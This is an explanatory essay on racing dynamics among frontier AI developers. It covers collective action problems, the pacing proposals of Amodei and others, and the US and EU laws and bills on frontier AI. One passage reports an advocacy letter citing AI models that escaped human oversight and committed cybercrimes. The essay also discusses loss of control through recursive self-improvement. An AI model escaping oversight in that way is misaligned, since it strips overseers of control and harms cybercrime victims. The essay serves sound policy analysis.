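# Competitive Races in Advanced AI and the Case for Governance Frameworks

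## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4, a language model, was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in 2023, but newer systems have since surpassed it. Training such systems takes supercomputers that cost billions of dollars, so only a handful of developers work at the frontier, most of them American or Chinese companies. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and their governments compete for economic and military advantage.

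Many researchers describe this competition as a race, in which each developer or state gains from reaching a capability before its rivals. When two newspapers chase the same story, one may publish while the other is still checking its facts. In the same way, an AI developer that takes time over safety may lose its place to one that does not, so even developers that would rather be careful feel pressure to hurry.

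Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out this worry as it applies to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. The worry is now standard in catalogues of AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy, has a category for "competitive dynamics", which includes the concern that companies will release insecure and error-prone systems to stay ahead.

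### The argument of October 2023

On 24 October 2023, a group of 24 researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which argued that the worry justified government action. The group came from several fields and countries. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist, and Gillian Hadfield had co-written the 2019 paper.

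They began by observing that societies govern pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy to reduce risk, but that AI had no comparable frameworks. Without them, "companies and countries may seek a competitive edge" by pushing AI capabilities forward while cutting corners on safety, or by handing key roles in society to AI systems with little human oversight. Cutting corners here means skipping or shortening safety research, testing, security or human checking to move faster or spend less. The passage is known for comparing AI developers to "manufacturers releasing waste into rivers to cut costs", because developers may collect the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences.

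Bengio and colleagues made a conditional claim that, without a governance framework, developers face a temptation to neglect costly testing to win, and even well-meaning ones might do so. They did not predict that every developer would be reckless. The risks they had in mind went well beyond faulty products, up to an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI, meaning systems that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals.

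A revised text of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) replaced "companies and countries" with "companies, militaries, and governments" and kept the river comparison. The version published in *Science* in May 2024, with a 25th author, also includes militaries but omits the comparison, which only illustrated the argument. Adding militaries extends the claim to organisations that do not lose customers when their equipment proves unsafe and seldom have to answer for it in court.

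The sentence about a competitive edge covers two separate failures. The first is underinvestment in safety, where a developer spends too little on making its system safe before other people use it. The second is delegation, where people give a decision or social role to an AI system and reduce or remove human checking. Underinvestment concerns the few developers at the frontier, but delegation can happen in any bank, ministry or army that uses AI, even one that has never built a model, if rivals who drop their human reviewers work faster and more cheaply. A thoroughly tested system may still make decisions that nobody checks, while a poorly tested one may do little harm under close supervision. A safety law for frontier developers would address underinvestment but might leave delegation almost untouched, so evidence for one should not automatically count as evidence for the other.

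### Externalities, collective action problems and common rules

Competition does not ordinarily make products dangerous. Askell and colleagues explain that companies have good reasons to sell safe products. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or refuse to buy it, and accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, companies would invest about as much in safety as society would want.

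These conditions are harder to meet with AI for two reasons. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex system is, just as airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software. Some of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than the one who decides on the action. Askell and colleagues use cars as an example. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure can injure a pedestrian as easily as the driver, but the pedestrian had no say in the purchase and no way to reward a more careful manufacturer. The protection that good brakes give pedestrians is also an externality, since pedestrians paid nothing for it.

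An externality explains why one company acting alone might take too little care. The argument needs a second idea, the collective action problem, to explain why companies that sincerely want to take more care might fail to do so. In a collective action problem, each party does best by defecting (doing what it would prefer the others not to do), although all would be better off if none defected.

The classic example comes from ice hockey in the years when players could choose whether to wear a helmet. A player who goes without one slightly improves his team's chances, but if everyone does, the advantage cancels out and the head injuries remain. EconPort, a university teaching site for economics, quotes a player who thought it foolish to go without a helmet but did so "because the other guys don't". A Taipei Times column (2005) about Thomas Schelling, the economist who made the case famous,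 draws the general lesson that free individual choice works remarkably well when people's rewards depend on their absolute performance, but breaks down when rewards depend on outperforming others. For AI, then, much depends on whether developers profit from having a good system or from having a better one than their rivals.

The same hockey player also described the way out: "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". A helmet requirement is a common rule, meaning one that binds every competitor at once, so no one loses their place by complying. Such a rule changes what each player can expect of the others, and need not change what they want.

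### Six premises

In these terms, the 2023 argument has six premises. Bengio and colleagues did not number them and left some unstated, but the conclusion depends on all six.

1. Speed and safety compete for the same resources. Careful development takes testing, research into a system's social effects and a willingness to delay or abandon a release, and Askell and colleagues expect it to need more time and money than careless development. Part of the cost can lie in the product itself: a self-driving car with a speed limiter is safer and also slower. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add a case from the car industry. Ford, under pressure from foreign manufacturers, set out to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. The premise is weakest where safety work also makes a product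 more useful, as when it makes a system follow instructions more reliably.

2. Being first pays. A company that arrives early can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it costly for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not hold for AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists find that arriving later is often the better position. Nor does the race need a finishing line. It may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, in which the pressure to hurry is greatest when the competitors are close together.

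3. Much of the harm falls on others. If a developer had to pay for all the damage its systems did, it would have a financial reason to prevent that damage, whatever its rivals were doing. It might still misjudge the danger, but that would be an error of knowledge, and competition would not be the main culprit.

4. No competitor can safely hold back alone. Developers who follow rigorous procedures will be slower, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, and so give the less scrupulous an advantage. They carry the point over to war with invented figures. A military leader who sees a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from a new AI weapon, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without it, may well choose the weapon. The example proves little about real armies, since the conclusion is already in the numbers, but it does show how a reasonable person could accept an enormous risk. From inside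 the industry, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how that company uses its own Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. They know the business, and they work for a company that would rather not be the one to pause.

5. A rule binding all would change the choice. This held for the hockey players because they wanted helmets in the first place. It holds for AI developers to the extent that they too would choose the slower and safer course if everyone else took it, which Askell and colleagues believe is true of many. A developer that doubts the danger, or that wants the lead for its own sake, is in a different position from the hockey player. For such a developer the rule would have to work through inspections and penalties.

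6. Governments can make such a rule and enforce it, across borders if need be. A hockey league can see who is wearing a helmet. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and that whoever carries on in secret while the others pause could inherit the lead.

The prediction about delegation depends little on the advantage of being first, because a company that replaces its human reviewers with AI saves money whether or not it was the first to do so. If latecomers in AI turned out to do just as well as pioneers, the case for expecting underinvestment in safety would be much weaker, but the case for expecting delegation would be about as strong as before.

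### The race in December 2026

The leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk's SpaceX competes with them. Karpf judged in September that Anthropic was winning (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). China is the main rival state. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers produced 35, according to the *research and development* chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026. Industry accounted for more than 90 per cent of notable models worldwide. Any restraint at the frontier therefore has to come from companies, or from governments acting on them.

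The question has become urgent mainly because AI does a growing share of AI research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. If AI also made that choice, the result would be what researchers call full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

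The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic from within for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore also limits what the public can learn about the race. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures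 on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that if AI development became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen, so that a small lead could become a large one. That would make an early lead more valuable and rushing for it more tempting. A developer far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, however, so the leader would not necessarily become more reckless. On this reasoning, the dangerous period is when several developers are still close together and each believes the gap is about to widen.

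Some leaders of the competing AI labs now say that the race should slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Karpf notes that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded favourably, but he objects that the industry should not be left to police itself. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in the main measure that Pachocki suggested. Such promises are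 voluntary, but Amodei has meanwhile gone further and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

There are three main positions on what should be done. Bengio, Hinton and their supporters want governments to impose common rules on every frontier developer, because they think competition prevents any developer from taking enough care on its own. Advocates of voluntary restraint, the approach on which Amodei says he founded Anthropic, hold that developers can restrain themselves and start a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's better safety practices to win staff, customers and public trust. Opponents of binding rules argue that they would slow useful work, protect the leading companies and give an advantage to any country that declined to adopt them.

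## The case for rules that bind every developer

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable AI model to help build later models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic would observe its own wait in the meantime, but only for 14 days. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, so some of the difference may be caution about an untried practice. The rest illustrates what supporters of binding rules have argued since 2023, that a company that believes in a precaution will take a little of it alone and several times as much if its rivals must take it too.

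Employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement from July 2026 with 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and senior figures at Google and Meta. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition makes it very hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they believed that slowing down was not currently possible and wanted to make it so.

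One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This matters in a collective action problem because a research chief who would prefer a slower race, but does not know whether rivals agree, has little reason to say so or to plan for one. The signatories' testimony deserves some weight because they know the pressure firsthand and many of them presumably profit from their employers' growth. But they selected themselves, and people can honestly report pressure without having measured its effect on safety.

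A coalition of campaign groups made a similar demand on 16 September, when 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. The letter is on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and its signers range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards, and they called for compulsory independent audits. They pointed to AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and to companies that had not been fully open about such incidents. They wrote that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies follow even their own commitments.

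The coalition's complaint is about trust, and it would apply even to a company with no rivals. The argument from racing applies even to a company that deserves trust. Inspectors are a remedy for distrust, but a race requires a rule that binds every competitor at the same time. Amodei makes both arguments. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that even if most of them behaved safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company".

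Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation can change what the market rewards. But he objects to hearing this from Amodei, whose company was then preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A reader can agree with Amodei that a common rule is necessary and still want someone else to draft it.

### How a rule changes a developer's choice

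A developer deciding whether to skip a safety step weighs the time saved against the possible consequences. A rule can make those consequences worse for the developer, make the omission easier to detect, or remove the advantage of saving time. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the version of their paper published in *Science*, contains the broadest list of such rules.

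Much of the list concerns information. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require incident reports, whistleblower protection, registration of frontier systems, and monitoring of both model development and supercomputer use. They also want outside auditors to be able to work on site from the start of a model's development, inspect its internal workings, and fine-tune it (train it a little further), which can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. These measures make it more likely that someone will catch a developer cutting corners, and they reassure other developers that their rivals are following the rules, but they don't make a model safer by themselves. Ice hockey players didn't need monitoring for this reassurance because they could see whether their rivals wore helmets.

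Requiring safety cases would change more. A safety case is a developer's structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. Companies already make them for aviation, medical devices and defence software. The developer identifies the hazards, explains how it has addressed them, and makes claims specific enough for others to disprove. The government sets the limits, has experts examine the argument, and holds the developer liable if its claims later prove false.

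Safety cases shift the burden of proof to the developer. When a developer may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, uncertainty about safety favours those who move fastest. Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so much uncertainty will remain. If developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, uncertainty delays release, and a company with better safety research may reach the market sooner. Competition would then reward safety research as well as speed. However, weak tests also make a convincing safety case hard to write. A regulator might have to choose between refusing every powerful system and accepting flawed arguments, and developers in a hurry would press for leniency.

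Requirements can also take effect automatically when AI reaches a stated capability. Bengio and colleagues see this as the key to agreement among people who expect very different rates of progress, since the strict requirements apply only if the capabilities arrive. This approach also makes it somewhat less attractive to reach a capability first, because the new requirements then apply to that developer before its rivals. But it gives developers a reason to test less rigorously or understate a new ability, so it works best when outside auditors judge whether a system has reached the stated capability.

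Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could evade human control, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. A company gains little by hurrying if it cannot proceed without permission. Bengio and colleagues also want governments to be ready to restrict such systems' autonomy in key social roles, the proposal that acts most directly on delegation.

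Liability addresses the externality by making developers pay for the harm they cause others. Bengio and colleagues would hold developers and owners liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, including harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they could not predict. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability alone would be a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes.

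Two of their demands needed no legislation. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, when an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. By their own reasoning, a company that did this alone would risk falling behind. They also wanted companies to publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified safety measures if a system reaches a specified dangerous capability. Regulators could then draw on the best of these commitments when setting standards for every developer.

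### Five principles and a speed limit

A developer with cooperative auditors and a persuasive safety case could still move as fast as it liked. Amodei's November essay goes further by proposing that the law limit speed directly.

Amodei has said that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, long focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, when few policymakers would consider anything stronger. By June 2026, Anthropic held in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

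The November essay sets out Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use, or commercial release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

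Internal use draws attention because AI models now write code for their successors. They do this inside the company, perhaps months before any customer sees them, so a law that applied only from release would miss this part of the race. Internal use is also hard to observe from outside, which is one reason for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like that of an employee. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors.

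The speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement. Amodei sees AI's role in AI research as a spectrum that begins with simple tasks such as writing code to filter data, and he offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line on it. He also says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. If every company waited, their order need not change, and each would have more time to examine its new model before relying on it. However, the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by advancing in smaller steps.

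Amodei wants capability thresholds beyond which no company could train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. This combines the milestone with something close to a safety case. The thresholds would need a measure of capability that rival developers and regulators all accept, and Pachocki and Kaplan already disagree about the merits of the main candidate. To keep China from catching up while American companies slow down, Amodei would tighten export controls and protect American models better against theft.

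### The demand for a prohibition

Some supporters of binding rules think even a slower race is far too dangerous. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that later signed the coalition's letter to the Senate, organised a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Bengio and Hinton. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it.

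Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares frontier development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure and repeated that the driver should stop (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to a delay of 84 days. On the same assumption, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, though Häggström would still call that a delay on the way to disaster.

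He also believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a stop both infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he thinks it can be built safely. They disagree about where the danger comes from. If the next few generations of AI are likely to be fatal no matter who builds them, a company loses little by giving up its place. If the danger depends mainly on how careful the builder is, as Amodei holds, it matters a great deal which company leads. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues allowed for both views, writing that if safety remained too difficult to ensure, "extreme governance measures would be needed" to keep competition and overconfidence from leading developers to cut corners.

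### The rules in force and in draft

Legislators have enacted much less than any of these groups want. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding law in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine grows with a company's turnover, so it remains a threat as developers get richer. But these duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and they largely exclude purely internal use.

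The main American laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The larger ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has a related statute, SB 315.

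These state laws require a company to keep the commitments in its framework, but let it choose those commitments. They help prevent a developer from announcing a careful policy and then quietly dropping it. They do less to counter competitive pressure, because a developer afraid of falling behind can write a less demanding framework and comply with it fully.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan tried to go further in June with a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covers companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations, and has a higher tier for those above $500 million. It provides for outside audits and protects whistleblowers, but its table of contents lists no emergency power to stop a model and no limit on speed. It would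 also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the same two members introduced a narrower and tougher bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

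- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- A company that in the past three years has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework that meets government minimums. It must undergo an independent audit every year.
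- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which may inspect its unredacted records at any time.

The government minimums would fix the main defect of the state laws, because a developer could no longer set its own standard. The test that verifiers apply is more doubtful. A verifier has to judge whether a company's precautions make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend a greater danger by forecasting a greater benefit. The developer also chooses its own verifier. The bill counters this with licences, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual review of the verifiers' independence, but it also shields a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the verifier was guilty of wilful misconduct.

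The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order with a new finding. If the developer objects, the Secretary has to justify the order, which puts the burden of proof on the government, where Bengio and colleagues did not want it. The power suits an emergency that officials can already see, but would be of little use against a model whose danger nobody could yet demonstrate.

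The penalties also vary in severity. A company in the top tier spends an average of at least $280 million a month on AI development. A single month-long violation could cost it up to about $30 million, roughly a tenth of that, which a company in a close race might be willing to pay. Defying an emergency order for a month could cost ten times as much, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may soon be outdated. The bill allows officials to raise it but not to lower it, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues estimated that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model needed 10²⁶ operations one year, an equally capable model would need only 4 × 10²⁵ the next and would fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

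In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to unnamed aides and others close to the talks, whom Reuters interviewed. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

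Anthropic also had a bill, and in October Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Amodei's November essay is stronger on both points. It would have the government license outside testers and block models through an administrative process. Karpf's worry about who drafts the rules therefore looks reasonable, because a company can argue for firm regulation in public while circulating a milder proposal in private.

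The table compares the main laws and bills whose terms are public or have been reported in some detail.

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Can it stop a release? | Does it limit speed? | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
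| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | No | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Yes, temporarily, for imminent catastrophic risk | No | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
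| Senate draft | Talks stalled, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Not in the reported terms | Not public |

The second-to-last column matters most for the argument about racing. Audits and reports may slow a developer down a little, but none of these measures would stop a developer from immediately using each new model to build the next. Amodei's outline is more demanding on this point than any of them.

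Supporters of binding rules also disagree about whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. The coalition and Amodei want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. A state law can in practice bind the whole industry, because no leading developer is likely to leave California. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal one, every developer would still face the same rule, but it would require less of them. In June, Anthropic opposed any override of state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework.

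None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action in early September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

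Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, although he has signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto whatever Congress passes, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

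## The case for voluntary restraint and competition on safety

Developers can change their own conduct faster than Congress can pass a law. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and by mid-October a team had begun work there. Laws on AI can also become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump gave another reason for leaving safety to the companies: frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily.

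None of this answers the argument from racing, since a company may be quick, flexible and expert and still cut corners because a rival does. Advocates of voluntary restraint need a reason to think that being careful can help a company compete. Amodei's "race to the top" is the best-known attempt to give one.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei explains the idea mainly through hiring. A company adopts a responsible practice that its rivals lack, and some researchers join the company because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They then have a business reason to copy it, whatever their managers think about the risks of AI. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

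Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that a company publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders scrutinise the whole industry. Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting something like market forces spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The equivalent in ice hockey would be the best players refusing to join teams that played without helmets. A team that wore helmets would lose a little speed but gain better players, so helmets could spread without a league rule. This mechanism applies fairly well to frontier AI because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose between employers.

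However, recruits can reward only what they can see. A candidate can easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether its testers had enough time before the last release. Competition for staff may therefore improve the visible parts of safety work and leave the rest unchanged. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a related worry that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and the companies they reject may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

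The evidence for the hiring effect comes mostly from Amodei himself, who calls the practice "X" and doesn't name the companies that copied it. Rivals have certainly accepted some of the same checks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. But METR organised that exercise for all four at once, and a company may agree to an inspection more readily when its competitors are taking part. That would be closer to following a common rule than to one company copying another.

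### Leading the race in order to change it

A leading company has more influence over its rivals' standards, but its lead also pushes the whole field to move faster. Amodei admits this tension and says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He adds in a footnote that a company can still raise its rivals' standards without leading, though less powerfully.

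Mowshowitz uses that footnote to argue against him. If a company can improve standards from second place, it has less reason to accept the extra speed that comes with leading. Anthropic's progress encourages its competitors both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race.

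The case for Anthropic trying to lead depends largely on what would happen if it slowed down. If another company would reach the same capabilities a few weeks later, the world loses little time because of Anthropic's lead, and the company's influence over standards could easily outweigh that loss. If its releases spur every competitor to invest and hurry, the loss could be much larger. Any developer that considers itself the most responsible can also use Amodei's argument to justify trying to lead, and if several believed this about themselves, they would race harder than if none did.

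Amodei calls the race to the top a powerful way to counteract a race to the bottom, which he regards as "very real", but he now wants legislation as well. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards his proposed legal framework. For example, he immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

### If-then commitments

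If-then commitments let a developer promise expensive precautions before having to pay for them. For example, it might test whether a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If the model can, the developer could not release it without protecting it against theft and blocking dangerous requests. Such a promise gives staff and outsiders something definite to hold the developer to.

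A voluntary promise to pause is hardest to keep when the condition that triggers it is met. A model with a dangerous new capability is probably valuable too, and rivals may be close to building their own. The company then has the strongest reason to reinterpret its test or rewrite its promise, and nobody can stop it if the promise is purely voluntary. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. A developer could protect itself by promising to hold back only if its rivals did the same, but then a single refusal would free every developer that had made such a promise.

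In December 2025, METR issued an updated account of the elements shared by the policies companies had published for assessing and reducing severe risks. Companies may have copied each other, as one would expect in a race to the top, but they could also see regulation coming, since California's SB 53 took effect the following month.

### Evaluators inside the company

A promise to go slowly does little to reassure rivals who cannot check it. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. These are external evaluators who work inside the company, where they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and question employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can also report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

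Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had also begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

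Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

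The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who acts for a government that can punish the bank. Asking the evaluators to leave would bring Anthropic bad publicity, which is a real deterrent for a company that recruits on its reputation for safety, but a much weaker one than losing a licence.

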